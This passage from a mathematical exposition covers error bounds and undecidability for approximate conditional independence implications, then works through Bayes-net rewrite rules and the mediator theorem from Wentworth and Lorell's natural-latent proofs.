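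For ε = 0.01 and q = 2¹⁹ − 1, the total entropy is 95 bits, so the extra term covers 0.95 bits of the conclusion's error. The premise errors total 0.000036 bits, so λ must be at least 1,380 to cover the remaining 0.05 bits. For ε = 0.005, taking q = 2³¹ − 1 shows that λ must exceed 15 million. In Matúš's case, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.005 raises λ from 51.5 to 101.5.

### Variables with a fixed number of values

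Limiting the number of values is a stronger restriction than limiting the entropy. The scaled-down variables from the parity example have about half a bit of entropy each but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1 possible values. If the number of values is fixed, every exact implication that holds for all distributions of that size gives some guarantee, even if the implication fails for almost entropic lists.

For a fixed number N of joint outcomes, if the exact implication holds, the conclusion's error must go to zero as the premise errors do, because the set of distributions is compact. Each distribution is a list of N non-negative numbers that add up to 1. These lists form a closed and bounded set, so every sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to a distribution in the set. Suppose the premise errors in some sequence went to zero while the conclusion's error stayed above 0.1 bits. Entropies are continuous,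 so the limit of a convergent subsequence would have premise errors of zero and a conclusion error of at least 0.1 bits, which contradicts the exact implication. The same reasoning works for any positive threshold in place of 0.1.

This argument gives no rate, but an inequality due to Łojasiewicz does. It concerns two continuous functions f and g on a closed and bounded set, where all three are semialgebraic, meaning that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe them. If g is zero wherever f is zero, there are numbers N and c such that

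|g|^N ≤ c · |f|

everywhere on the set. Entropies involve logarithms and are not semialgebraic, so one has to start from the probabilities.

1. The statement X ⊥ Y | Z holds exactly when p(x,y,z) · p(z) − p(x,z) · p(y,z) is zero for all values. Let f be the largest absolute value of these differences over all the premises, and let g be the same for the conclusion.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, f is at most 1.18 times the square root of the summed premise errors in bits.
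3. Łojasiewicz's inequality bounds g by a constant times f^(1/N).
4. If g is small, the conclusion's error in bits is at most a constant times g^0.4. The power is below 1 because some values of Z may be rare and because entropy changes steeply near zero probabilities.

Together these steps give a power law, in which the conclusion's error is at most c · (sum of the premise errors)^r for some constant c and some r > 0.

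The general estimates of N are far too large to use. *Improved effective Łojasiewicz inequality and applications* (2022) proves that N is at most (8d)^(2(n+7)), where d is the highest degree of the polynomials and n is the number of coordinates, here the number of joint outcomes. This estimate does not depend on the number of polynomials, so extra premises don't increase it. But even four binary variables have 16 joint outcomes, and with d = 2 the estimate is 16⁴⁶, or about 2 × 10⁵⁵. The square-root bound is far better for the implication that follows from Matúš's inequalities.

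Exponents can be very large for general polynomials. *An Effective Łojasiewicz Inequality for Real Polynomials* notes examples where the exponent is at least dⁿ. A small case is the set of polynomials x₁², x₁ − x₂² and x₂ − x₃², whose only common zero is the origin. At x₃ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.01 and x₁ = 0.0001, the last two are zero and the first is 10⁻⁸, the eighth power of x₃. Each further variable in the chain doubles the exponent. These polynomials don't express independence, so they don't show that independence statements need such exponents.

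The guarantee can also get worse as the number of values grows. In Matúš's case the effect is mild, because H is at most the logarithm of the number of values of B or D. Going from 2 values to 1,024 raises this maximum from 1 to 10, and the square-root term grows by a factor of about 3.2. For Zhang and Yeung's implication, the example with lines and parabolas shows that no single guarantee covers all sizes. The more values the variables can take, the smaller the premise errors must be to guarantee a conclusion error of at most, say, half a bit.

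### Implications that need positive probabilities

Compactness does not help with an implication that holds only for strictly positive distributions. The set of these distributions is bounded but not closed, because positive probabilities can converge to zero. The limit may then lie outside the set, where the exact implication can fail, as happens when noisy copies of a fair bit converge to exact copies.

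Requiring every joint probability to be at least a fixed α > 0 makes the set of allowed distributions closed again. The argument then works for any implication that holds for strictly positive distributions, and Łojasiewicz's inequality again gives a power law. Its constants depend on α and may grow without limit as α goes to zero. For the intersection property, Marton's theorem gives a stronger, linear bound with an explicit factor.

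### Which guarantee applies

The table lists the condition for each type of guarantee. Here s is the sum of the premise errors.

| Guarantee | Condition | Bound on the conclusion's error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The implication holds for all polymatroids, or some unconditional entropy inequality gives the bound directly | λ · s | Independencies read off a Bayes net |
| Power law | The number of values is fixed, and the implication holds for all distributions of that size, or for all strictly positive ones if every joint probability is at least α | c · s^r, where c and r may depend on the number of values and on α | Zhang and Yeung's implication for binary variables |
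| Entropy-dependent | The implication holds for all almost entropic lists | λ · s + ε · (total entropy), with λ depending on ε | The implication from Matúš's inequalities, where the bound becomes a square root |
| None | The number of values is unlimited and the statement fails for some almost entropic list, or the implication needs positive probabilities and these have no lower limit | No function of s that goes to zero with s, even if the total entropy is limited | Zhang and Yeung's conditional inequality; the intersection property |

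An implication can meet several of the first three conditions, and then all the corresponding bounds apply.

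## Why no list of axioms and no algorithm settles every implication

All these guarantees depend on knowing that the exact implication holds. In small cases, a proof or a counterexample is usually quick to find. But no finite list of rules proves every true implication, and no algorithm can always tell true implications from false ones.

### An infinite family of rules

Kenig recounts that Studený proved in 1990 that no finite set of rules generates all the true implications among conditional independence statements. His proof uses a family of implications. The first one that cannot be derived from the semi-graphoid axioms has the premises A ⊥ B | C, A ⊥ C | D and A ⊥ D | B, and the conclusion A ⊥ C | B. Contraction does not apply to any two of the premises, and the other axioms can only swap the two sides of a premise.

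Entropy gives a short proof. By the chain rule, I(A;B|C) = I(A;BC) − I(A;C). Expanding all three premise errors in this way and regrouping the terms gives

I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|D) + I(A;D|B) = I(A;C|B) + I(A;D|C) + I(A;B|D).

The conclusion's error is one of the terms on the right, so it is at most the sum of the premise errors. No smaller factor than 1 works, because both that sum and the conclusion's error are 1 bit when B is constant and A, C and D are copies of one fair bit.

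The same cancellation works for a cycle of any length n. The premises are A ⊥ B₁ | B₂, A ⊥ B₂ | B₃ and so on up to A ⊥ Bₙ | B₁, and the conclusion is A ⊥ B₂ | B₁. But if we drop any one premise, the rest imply only themselves, their mirror images and statements that always hold.

Because of this, no finite list of valid rules can derive every true implication. Suppose no rule on the list has more than r premises, and take a cycle with n > r. Each rule can use at most r of the n premises, and since the rule is valid, its conclusion follows from those premises alone and so is nothing new. Applying the rules therefore never yields anything beyond the premises, although the implication is true.

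Every implication in this family has an error factor of 1, so the lack of a finite axiom system does not by itself prevent good error bounds. The lack of one doesn't rule out an algorithm either, since solving the linear program for the error factor proves each of these implications.

### Encoding algebra in independencies

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance correctly and always stop. The usual way to prove this is to translate a problem known to be undecidable into the new one.

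Christian Herrmann did this in 1995 for embedded multivalued dependencies, the database rules that concern only some of a table's columns. He started from the word problem for finite monoids, which are finite sets with an associative multiplication and an identity element. The problem is to decide whether given equations between products, such as xy = z, imply another equation in every finite monoid.

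Herrmann's theorem does not carry over directly to random variables, because some implications hold for database rules but not for conditional independence, and vice versa. *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication* (Li, 2022) follows the same plan with new arguments for random variables. The premises force the variables to behave like elements of a finite abelian group, a set with an addition like that of the whole numbers modulo 5.

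1. **Seven variables encode the addition.** Three of them, A₁, A₂ and A₃, are mutually independent. The others stand for sums: A₁₂ for A₁ + A₂, A₁₃ for A₁ + A₃, A₂₃ for A₂ + A₃, and A₁₂₃ for all three. The premises cover six triples, such as (A₁, A₂, A₁₂) and (A₁₂, A₃, A₁₂₃). In each triple the variables are pairwise independent and any two determine the third, as in the parity example. Li proves that every distribution with these properties comes from a finite abelian group, up to renaming the values. The addition is associative because one can compute A₁₂₃ either from A₁₂ and A₃ or from A₁ and A₂₃.
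2. **Further variables encode maps.** These are maps g from the group to itself with g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). The variable U = A₁ − g(A₂) represents g, and premises with two auxiliary variables ensure that U has this form.
3. **Functional dependencies encode multiplication.** Take U₁ = A₁ − g₁(A₂), U₂ = A₂ − g₂(A₃) and U₃ = A₁ − g₃(A₃). Since U₁ + g₁(U₂) = A₁ − g₁(g₂(A₃)), U₁ and U₂ together determine U₃ exactly when g₃ is the result of applying g₂ and then g₁.
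4. **The equations become an implication.** Maps of this kind can represent every finite monoid. The given equations turn into premises, and the equation in question turns into the conclusion that one variable determines another.

For example, if g₁ doubles numbers modulo 5 and g₂ triples them, applying both multiplies each number by 6, which leaves it unchanged modulo 5. So U₁ + 2U₂ = A₁ − A₃.

The implication holds for all distributions exactly when the equation follows in all finite monoids, so an algorithm that decides implications would also solve the word problem for finite monoids, which is undecidable. The construction uses functional dependencies, but Li shows that the problem remains undecidable for ordinary statements whose three groups of variables don't overlap.

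Kühne and Yashfe (2022) independently reached the same conclusion in *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids*. A matroid is a polymatroid whose entropies are whole numbers and at most 1 for each single variable, as in the parity example. Kühne and Yashfe prove that no algorithm can decide whether a given matroid's entropies are proportional to those of some distribution.

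Kühne and Yashfe's matroids encode groups, which are monoids in which every element has an inverse. Three independent variables b₁, b₂ and b₃ serve as a frame. For each generator s of the group and each pair of frame variables bᵢ and bⱼ, there is a variable that can be thought of as bᵢ − s(bⱼ). A relation between three generators appears as a triple of variables in which any two determine the third. The construction starts from Slobodskoi's theorem that no algorithm decides whether some equations force a given element to be the identity in every finite group. For each instance of this problem, Kühne and Yashfe compute a finite family of matroids, and at least one of them comes from a distribution exactly when the element can differ from the identity.

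This becomes a question about implication if we list all the independencies and functional dependencies in the matroid and ask whether they imply that the variables are constant.

### Whether the exact implication holds

A search can refute every false implication, but it runs forever on a true one. *Decision Problems in Information Theory* (Abo Khamis, Kolaitis and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that, for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, looks for a counterexample in which every variable has at most N values. The premises are polynomial equations in the probabilities, and the failure of the conclusion is a polynomial condition. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide all such statements about real numbers, so the search at each N finishes.

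Combined with Li's theorem, this shows that no search can confirm every true implication. If one could, running it alongside the search for counterexamples would make the problem decidable, because one of the two would always stop. So even an infinite list of axioms isn't enough if a program can generate it. A program can also list every proof in standard set theory, so if set theory proves no false implications, it must leave some true ones unproved.

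Counterexamples can also be extremely large. If a computable function bounded the number of values that a counterexample needs, the procedure could stop at that bound and declare the implication true. No such function exists, so for any computable bound, some false implications have only counterexamples that exceed it. Li draws the same conclusion about the alphabet sizes that some communication networks need.

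### Whether a given factor works

Refuting a proposed λ is easier than refuting an exact implication, because a counterexample need not satisfy the premises exactly. For example, the four-row distribution with ε = 0.01 refutes every factor up to 33 for its implication. If a distribution violates the bound, so do all distributions close enough to it, so searching distributions with rational probabilities is enough. Abo Khamis and colleagues show that each check can be exact, because a comparison between sums of logarithms is equivalent to one between products of powers.

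No one knows whether a search can confirm every λ that works. The linear program confirms many, and adding copied variables extends it, but Csirmaz mentions signs that the known methods do not yield all valid entropy inequalities.

Checking whether a given λ works is a special case of deciding whether a linear entropy inequality holds for all distributions. *Information inequality problem over set functions* (2023) calls the decidability of that problem "a major open question in the foundations of information theory". Li's theorem does not settle this question, because the theorem concerns inequalities that hold only under conditions.

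### Whether any factor works

No algorithm can decide whether some finite λ exists. Yashfe (2025) proves in *On the recognition problem for limits of entropy functions* that no algorithm can decide whether a given matroid is almost entropic, and names the undecidability of approximate implication as a consequence.

Take a matroid whose variables do not split into two independent groups. Let the premises be all its independencies and functional dependencies, and let the conclusion be that some variable X with entropy 1 in the matroid is constant.

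1. Any polymatroid that satisfies the premises exactly is a multiple of the matroid. This holds for all polymatroids, so it also holds approximately with a finite factor. If the premise errors are small compared with H(X), dividing all the entropies by H(X) gives a list close to the matroid.
2. If the matroid is almost entropic, some distributions have premise errors near zero and H(X) near 1, so no factor works.
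3. If it is not almost entropic, no distribution's entropies come close to it, even after rescaling. By step 1, the premise errors must then add up to at least some fixed fraction of H(X), and this gives a finite factor.

A finite factor therefore exists exactly when the matroid is not almost entropic.

Yashfe's matroids again encode groups. The hard part is recovering a group from a matroid that is only a limit of distributions. Yashfe does this by using a version of Desargues' theorem, a classical result about lines and points, to show that the recovered multiplication is associative. Copying variables lifts the configuration from a plane into space, where the theorem is easier to prove.

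This encoding also shows that finite factors can be too large to compute. Some groups with finitely many generators and defining equations have no algorithm that decides whether an element is the identity. For suitable groups of this kind, Yashfe's reduction assigns each element a finite family of matroids. The element is the identity exactly when none of these matroids is almost entropic, in which case all the corresponding implications have finite factors.

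Suppose a computable function gave an upper limit on every finite error factor. We could then detect that an element is not the identity by searching for a distribution that violates the bound with this limit as λ, and detect that it is the identity by searching through the consequences of the defining equations. Running both searches would always tell us whether a given element is the identity, which no algorithm can do for these groups. So no computable function bounds all finite error factors. For implications that hold for all polymatroids, however, the error factor is at most 2^(2ⁿ−2).

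The same reasoning rules out a search that detects every implication without a finite factor. The next table summarizes the three questions.

| Question | Can a search confirm every "yes"? | Can a search refute every "no"? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the exact implication hold? | no | yes | no |
| Does a given λ work? | unknown | yes | unknown |
| Does any λ work? | unknown | no | no |

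If a search could confirm every λ that works, running it for λ = 1, 2, 3 and so on in parallel would also confirm every "yes" to the last question.

### What remains decidable

Many implications that come up in practice belong to classes that have a reliable test for exact implication.

| Class | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated or functional premises | Two-row tables | At most 2ⁿ − 1 tables |
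| Premises without conditions | Derive everything that follows by the semi-graphoid axioms | At most 4ⁿ statements |
| Recursive basis of one Bayes net | d-separation | Proportional to the number of arrows |
| Any premises on four discrete variables | Look up the known classification | 18,300 possible sets of independencies |
| Any premises, at most k values per variable | Real algebra | Up to kⁿ unknown probabilities |

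The running times in the first two rows are for the simplest methods. Faster algorithms exist for many cases, including polynomial-time algorithms when the conclusion has the same form as the premises.

František Matúš finished classifying the sets of independencies possible among four variables in 1999, after earlier work with Studený. The semi-graphoid axioms allow 26,424 sets, but only 18,300 of them occur in actual distributions. An implication among four variables holds if every one of these 18,300 sets that contains the premises also contains the conclusion.

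Conditional mutual independence means that several groups of variables are all independent of one another given C. A statement of this kind that mentions every variable can be split into saturated statements. For example, X₁, X₂ and X₃ are mutually independent given Y exactly when X₁ ⊥ X₂X₃ | Y and X₂ ⊥ X₃ | X₁Y. The two-row test therefore covers any collection of such statements. *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (Guo, Yeung and Guo, 2026) deals with statements that leave some variables out. It rewrites each statement in a canonical form, then gives an exact criterion for when one implies another. The groups may overlap, so the criterion also covers functional dependencies, but it handles only a single premise.

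Real algebra quickly requires too much computation as variables are added, since twenty binary variables already have more than a million joint probabilities. *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) concludes that the problem is harder than one might have expected, although a gap remains between the known lower and upper bounds on its complexity.

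Small changes to these classes can make the problem undecidable. An earlier paper by Li, *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication* (2021), shows that the problem is undecidable if the number of values is limited for just one variable instead of all of them, even when that variable has only two values. d-separation settles every question about one Bayes net, but *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (2024) proves that no algorithm can settle every question about distributions that satisfy two nets at once.

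### Searching for a proof and a counterexample in parallel

For an implication outside these classes, it is practical to search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. The search for a proof can run forever if the implication is false, as can the search for a counterexample if it is true.

To prove an implication, one can try the linear program first, then add copied variables if it fails. Two-row tables, parity examples and exact copies of one bit are quick to check and refute many false implications. After that, a computer can search for counterexamples by maximizing the ratio of the conclusion's error to the sum of the premise errors, first over binary variables and then over variables with more values.

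The highest ratio found is a lower limit on the error factor. If the ratio keeps growing while the premise errors shrink, the limiting distribution is worth checking for a violation of the exact implication, as with noisy copies. If there is no violation, the implication may be true but have no finite factor. Proving that no finite factor works requires a formula for an infinite sequence of distributions, since any finite number of them rules out only the factors up to some limit.

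## Which Bayes-net rewrite rules in natural-latent proofs keep their error bounded

Proofs about natural latents derive implications by rewriting Bayes nets, carrying an error bound from each net to the next. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, such as a person and an AI system, that assign the same probabilities to what they both observe. Each agent explains the observations with its own latent variables, which it doesn't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which one agent can express its latent variables in terms of the other's.

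### Mediation and redundancy

Take two observables X₁ and X₂ and a latent variable L. The conditions are:

- **Mediation:** X₁ ⊥ X₂ | L. The latent variable accounts for all the dependence between the observables.
- **Redundancy:** L ⊥ X₂ | X₁ and L ⊥ X₁ | X₂. Either observable alone gives as much information about L as both together.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable region of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant regions are nearly independent.

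This form of redundancy comes from the March version of *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). The later version strengthens it by requiring each observable to determine L by itself, so the errors become H(L|X₁) and H(L|X₂).

The main theorem is that if a latent variable M mediates between the observables and another, N, is redundant, then under one further condition N gives no information about the observables beyond what M gives. An agent with a natural latent can therefore express it in terms of any mediating latent that the other agent uses. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee, because the other agent could use X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, and each trivially mediates between the two.

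### Rules for rewriting one diagram

The rules come from *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* by johnswentworth (Wentworth's forum name) and Lorell (2023). Each diagram describes a property of a fixed distribution P. A diagram's error is D(P‖P_G), the sum of I(Xᵢ;Rᵢ|Paᵢ) over all variables Xᵢ, where Paᵢ are the parents of Xᵢ and Rᵢ are its earlier non-parents.

**Re-rooting a chain** leaves the error exactly the same. The chain X₁ → X₂ → … → Xₙ can start at any of its variables, with the arrows pointing away from the new starting point. Reversing the first arrow replaces p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) with p(x₂) · p(x₁|x₂). Both equal p(x₁,x₂), so P_G is unchanged, and reversing further arrows one at a time moves the root along the chain. The same argument works for any tree in which each node has at most one parent.

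Starting the chain at a different variable can change the individual error terms but not their total. In the earlier chain of four variables, the terms for X₃ and X₄ were 0.01 and 0.02 bits. If I(X₂;X₄|X₃) is 0.015 bits, starting the chain at X₄ gives terms of 0.015 bits each for X₂ and X₁, so the total is still 0.03 bits.

**Transfer from a nearby distribution.** If a distribution Q factorizes exactly over a diagram and D(P‖Q) is at most ε, then P satisfies the diagram with an error of at most ε, because no distribution that factorizes over the diagram is closer to P than P_G.

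The bound can be loose, since D(P‖Q) also includes errors unrelated to independence. For example, if P describes 100 independent flips of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, and Q describes 100 independent flips of a fair coin, then D(P‖Q) is 0.72 bits even though the flips are exactly independent under P.

The order of P and Q in the divergence also matters. Suppose that under P, A and B are both 1 with probability 0.001 and both 0 otherwise, while under Q they are always 0. A and B are independent under Q, and D(Q‖P) is only 0.0014 bits, but I(A;B) under P is 0.0114 bits. The ratio of I(A;B) to D(Q‖P) grows without limit as the probability of 1 shrinks. D(P‖Q) is infinite here because an outcome with positive probability under P has probability 0 under Q.

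Under the smaller rules in the 2023 list, one can also add an arrow, or merge two nodes into one that keeps all their arrows, as long as this creates no loop. One can also replace a diagram with A ← C → B if C d-separates A from B. None of these changes increases the error.

Another rule on the list was wrong. It allowed any reordering within a complete subgraph, a group of nodes with an arrow between every pair, as long as this created no loop. The collider A → B ← C is a counterexample. A and B form a complete subgraph, so the rule would allow A ← B ← C, which implies A ⊥ C | B. If B is the parity of independent fair bits A and C, the collider has no error, but the new diagram has an error of 1 bit.

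The rule fails here because the arrow from C enters the subgraph at B but not at A. johnswentworth and Lorell have since marked the rule as wrong, noting that it still holds when no arrows enter the subgraph. More generally, reordering is safe if all the nodes in the group have the same set S of outside parents, because their factors then multiply to p(group | S) in any order. Adding the arrow C → A to the collider would meet this condition, but the diagram would then be complete and no longer express any independence.

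In October 2024 a single rule replaced the list:

If every distribution that factorizes over G₁ also factorizes over G₂, then D(P‖P_G₂) ≤ D(P‖P_G₁).

The proof applies the transfer rule with P_G₁ as the nearby distribution. P_G₁ factorizes over G₁ and therefore over G₂, and its divergence from P is the error of G₁. The faulty reordering does not meet the rule's condition because the parity distribution factorizes over the collider but not over the chain.

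### Combining several diagrams

**The Frankenstein rule** combines two or more diagrams over the same variables into a new one. It applies when the variables can be ordered so that no arrow in any of the diagrams points backwards. Each variable in the new diagram can then take all its incoming arrows from any one of the originals. The new diagram's error is at most the sum of the originals' errors.

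The reason is that, when the diagrams share a variable ordering, each diagram's error is a sum with one term per variable. The new diagram takes each variable's term from the diagram that supplied that variable's arrows. Its error is the sum of these terms, and the omitted terms are never negative.

Tracking the terms separately gives a tighter bound. Suppose the terms for the second, third and fourth variables are 0.01, 0.02 and 0 bits in one diagram and 0, 0.05 and 0.03 bits in the other. If the new diagram takes the second and third variables' arrows from the first diagram and the fourth's from the other, its error is 0.06 bits. Adding the two diagrams' totals would give 0.11 bits.

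A two-variable example shows why the common ordering is needed. Every distribution satisfies both A → B and B → A without error. A has no incoming arrows in A → B, and B has none in B → A, so taking each variable's incoming arrows from those diagrams gives a new diagram with no arrows, which requires A and B to be independent. If they are copies of one fair bit, the new diagram has an error of 1 bit. That error is the new diagram's term for the later variable, I(A;B), which neither original diagram contains.

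If a diagram omits some variables, one has to add them before using the rule. Each missing variable can go at the end of the ordering, with an arrow from every earlier variable. This adds no error because the new variable has no earlier non-parents.

**Joint independence** is a special case of the Frankenstein rule. Suppose each of n variables is nearly independent of all the others together, with I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ, where X₋ᵢ means all the variables except Xᵢ. Then all n are jointly independent with an error of at most ε₁ + … + εₙ. The proof uses one diagram for each i, in which Xᵢ has no arrows and the other variables form a complete subgraph in numerical order. Taking each Xᵢ from the i-th diagram gives a combined diagram with no arrows. The result also holds if every statement is conditional on another variable Y.

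The finer bound is slightly better because the first variable in the ordering has no variables before it, so its term is zero. We can choose the ordering, so we can drop the largest εᵢ from the sum. For three dice with errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 bits, this lowers the bound from 0.08 to 0.03 bits. The finer bound is exact for n copies of a fair bit, where every εᵢ is 1 and the joint error is n − 1.

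**Stitching** joins two diagrams that share only some of their variables. One diagram covers X and Y, the other covers Z and Y, and each letter can stand for several variables. The rule has three further conditions:

- X ⊥ Z | Y, which makes Y a Markov blanket between X and Z.
- No variable in Y has both a parent in X in one diagram and a parent in Z in the other.
- Some ordering of all the variables respects both diagrams.

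In the stitched diagram, the variables in X and Z keep their parents. A variable in Y takes its parents from the diagram in which it has a parent in X or Z, or from either diagram if it has no such parent. The stitched diagram's error is at most the sum of the two original diagrams' errors plus I(X;Z|Y).

To see why, write F for the factorization of the X–Y diagram and G for that of the Z–Y diagram. The three errors add up to the average of

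log₂ [ p(x,y,z) · p(y) / (F · G) ].

The product F · G contains two factors for every variable in Y, one of which belongs to the stitched diagram. The unused factors involve only variables in Y and together form a probability distribution for Y. The average therefore splits into the error of the stitched diagram and a second divergence, which is never negative.

johnswentworth and Lorell motivate the rule with a control system and its environment, which interact only through sensors and actuators. A small version has an environment E, a sensor reading S, a controller state K and an action A. The controller's diagram is S → K → A, and the diagram for the environment is E → S → A, in which K does not appear. If K ⊥ E | SA, the stitched diagram is E → S → K → A. Its error is exactly the sum of the three errors:

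I(A;S|K) + I(A;E|S) + I(K;E|SA) = I(K;E|S) + I(A;ES|K).

The ban on parents from both sides is necessary. If X, Y and Z are copies of one fair bit, the diagrams X → Y and Z → Y both hold exactly, as does the blanket condition. If Y took its parents only from X → Y, Z would have no arrows and the error would be 1 bit.

### Why the rules carry errors, and what they leave out

All these proofs use the chain rule for entropy or divergence and drop nonnegative terms. They don't require positive probabilities. Unlike the proof of the double Markov property, they never replace a nearly determined variable with an exactly determined one.

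In a review of johnswentworth and Lorell's post, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether such rules could be fully classified. For a single starting diagram, d-separation gives a full classification, since G₁ implies G₂ exactly when every premise in G₂'s recursive basis is a d-separation in G₁. For two starting diagrams, the 2024 undecidability result on pairs of Bayes nets rules out a complete list of rules that a program could apply. Any independence statement A ⊥ B | C can be written as a diagram, A ← C → B with the other variables added at the end, so a program with such a list could decide the questions that the result proved undecidable.

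### The mediator theorem

The theorem for n observables, written together as X, has these premises:

- X₁, …, Xₙ are independent given M. The error e is the error of the diagram with an arrow from M to each observable.
- N ⊥ Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ for every i, with error rᵢ. One can ignore any single observable without losing information about N.
- M ⊥ N | X, with error b. The two latent variables are related only through the observables.

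The conclusion is N ⊥ X | M. Roughly, information that several observables share has to pass through M, and information about N is always shared.

The third premise excludes a parity relation between the latent variables and the observables. Let X₁, X₂ and N be independent fair bits, and let M indicate whether N and X₁ differ. Mediation and redundancy hold exactly, but once M is known, N determines X₁. The conclusion therefore has an error of 1 bit, as does the third premise.

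The diagram proof carries out steps 1 to 3 separately for each i and then combines the results.

| Step | Diagram | Rule | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M → every observable, X₋ᵢ → N | stitching across X | e + rᵢ + b |
| 2 | the same, with M → N added | adding an arrow | e + rᵢ + b |
| 3 | N → M, both → X₋ᵢ, and M → Xᵢ | merging X₋ᵢ into one node, then reordering | e + rᵢ + b |
| 4 | N → M → each observable | Frankenstein, with Xᵢ taken from the i-th diagram | n(e + b) + r₁ + … + rₙ |
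| 5 | N → M → X | merging the observables | n(e + b) + r₁ + … + rₙ |

The reordering in step 3 is safe because no arrow enters the group formed by M, X₋ᵢ and N. In step 4, the ordering N, M, X₁, …, Xₙ is consistent with all n diagrams. For two observables with each rᵢ at most r, the total is 2(e + r + b), which is the bound in the March version.

A proof in *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* replaces the diagrams with the chain rule. Expanding I(N;MXᵢ|X₋ᵢ) in both orders shows that

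I(N;Xᵢ|MX₋ᵢ) = rᵢ + b − I(N;M|X₋ᵢ) ≤ rᵢ + b.

To get from this to the conclusion, split I(N;X|M) into one term for each observable, I(N;Xᵢ|MX₁…Xᵢ₋₁). Adding the later observables to N cannot decrease this term, so

I(N;Xᵢ|MX₁…Xᵢ₋₁) ≤ I(Xᵢ;Xᵢ₊₁…Xₙ|MX₁…Xᵢ₋₁) + I(N;Xᵢ|MX₋ᵢ).

The first term on the right is at most e by the d-separation bound, and it is zero for i = n because no observables remain. Adding up gives

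I(N;X|M) ≤ (n − 1)e + r₁ + … + rₙ + nb.

This bound is e smaller than the one from the diagram proof. The diagram in step 4 also encodes the independence of the observables given M, which accounts for exactly e of its error.

The coefficient n − 1 can't be reduced. Let the observables be n fair bits, random except that their sum is always even, let M be constant, and let N record all of them. The mediation error is 1 bit. The redundancy errors are zero because any n − 1 of the bits determine the last one, and b is zero because M is constant. But N contains all n − 1 bits of information in X, and M contains none. With 1,000 observables, a mediation error of 1 bit can leave 999 bits unexplained.

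### Grouping the observables

Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the observables into a few large batches to avoid this growth. The gain from batching can be large even when mediation is exact. For example, suppose a coin's bias M is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and N records whether most of 2,001 flips were heads. The flips are independent given M and they determine N, so e and b are both zero.

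If we treat each flip as a separate observable, a single flip affects the majority only when the other 2,000 are tied, which has probability 1/2,001. In that case, the flip determines the majority and provides 1 bit. Each rᵢ is therefore 1/2,001 bits, and the bound is exactly 1 bit, which is useless for a yes-or-no variable. If we instead treat the first 1,000 flips and the other 1,001 as two observables, each redundancy error is about 0.029 bits and the bound falls to about 0.058 bits. The actual error is about 0.029 bits.

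### When each observable determines the latent variable

The stronger form of redundancy gives a simpler theorem, in which M itself nearly determines N. For any two disjoint groups of observables A and B,

H(N|M) ≤ I(A;B|M) + H(N|A) + H(N|B).

This is the earlier three-variable inequality H(Z) ≤ I(A;B) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B), with every term also conditioned on M. Dropping M from the last two terms can only increase them. The proof no longer needs M ⊥ N | X. The bound doesn't grow with n, because two observables are enough. If mediation has error e and each of the two observables determines N with error at most r, the bound is e + 2r.

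Wentworth and Lorell also prove this version with diagrams, using one additional rule that they call the Dangly Bit Lemma. If X nearly determines Y, one can attach a copy of Y to X in any diagram. This increases the error by the information that Y shares with the other variables given X, which is at most H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y given X.

In one numerical example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias M in two batches of 1,000. N is the median of the first batch, which is 1 if most of those flips were heads. The first batch determines N exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about N. Using the larger error for both batches bounds H(N|M) at 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and the actual value is about 0.041 bits.

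The stronger condition also excludes cases that the weaker one allows. A single flip gives little information about which side will be in the majority, so H(N|Xᵢ) is large for every flip, even though any one flip is almost always unnecessary given the others.

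## Natural-latent proofs that do not transfer step by step

Many natural latents satisfy only the weaker form of redundancy, in which neither observable determines the latent variable. A comment under Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a mirror fogs up and skin gets goose pimples below about the same threshold temperature. Given the temperature, the mirror gives no further information about the skin, and given the mirror, the skin adds little information about the temperature. The temperature is therefore a natural latent, but neither observable determines its exact value. Whether the temperature is below the threshold is also a natural latent, and each observable nearly determines it.

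Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent deterministic if each observable determines it, and call the weaker kind stochastic. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered money for an answer to the general question of whether a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, with comparable error. A short proof shows that the answer is yes for exact conditions, but one step of that proof has no error bound, so the question stayed open for approximate conditions until August 2026.

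### The exact proof

Let L be a natural latent over X₁ and X₂, with these errors:

- e = I(X₁;X₂|L) for mediation
- r₁ = I(L;X₁|X₂) and r₂ = I(L;X₂|X₁) for redundancy

If all three are zero, the proof takes three steps.

1. The redundancy conditions are the premises of the double Markov property. So there is a variable W that X₁ and X₂ each determine, with L ⊥ X₁X₂ | W.
2. Mediation makes W a function of L, because H(W|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + H(W|X₁) + H(W|X₂), and all three terms on the right are zero.
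3. By the chain rule, I(X₁;X₂|W) ≤ I(X₁;L|W) + I(X₁;X₂|LW). The first term is zero by step 1. The second equals I(X₁;X₂|L), because L determines W, so it is zero too.

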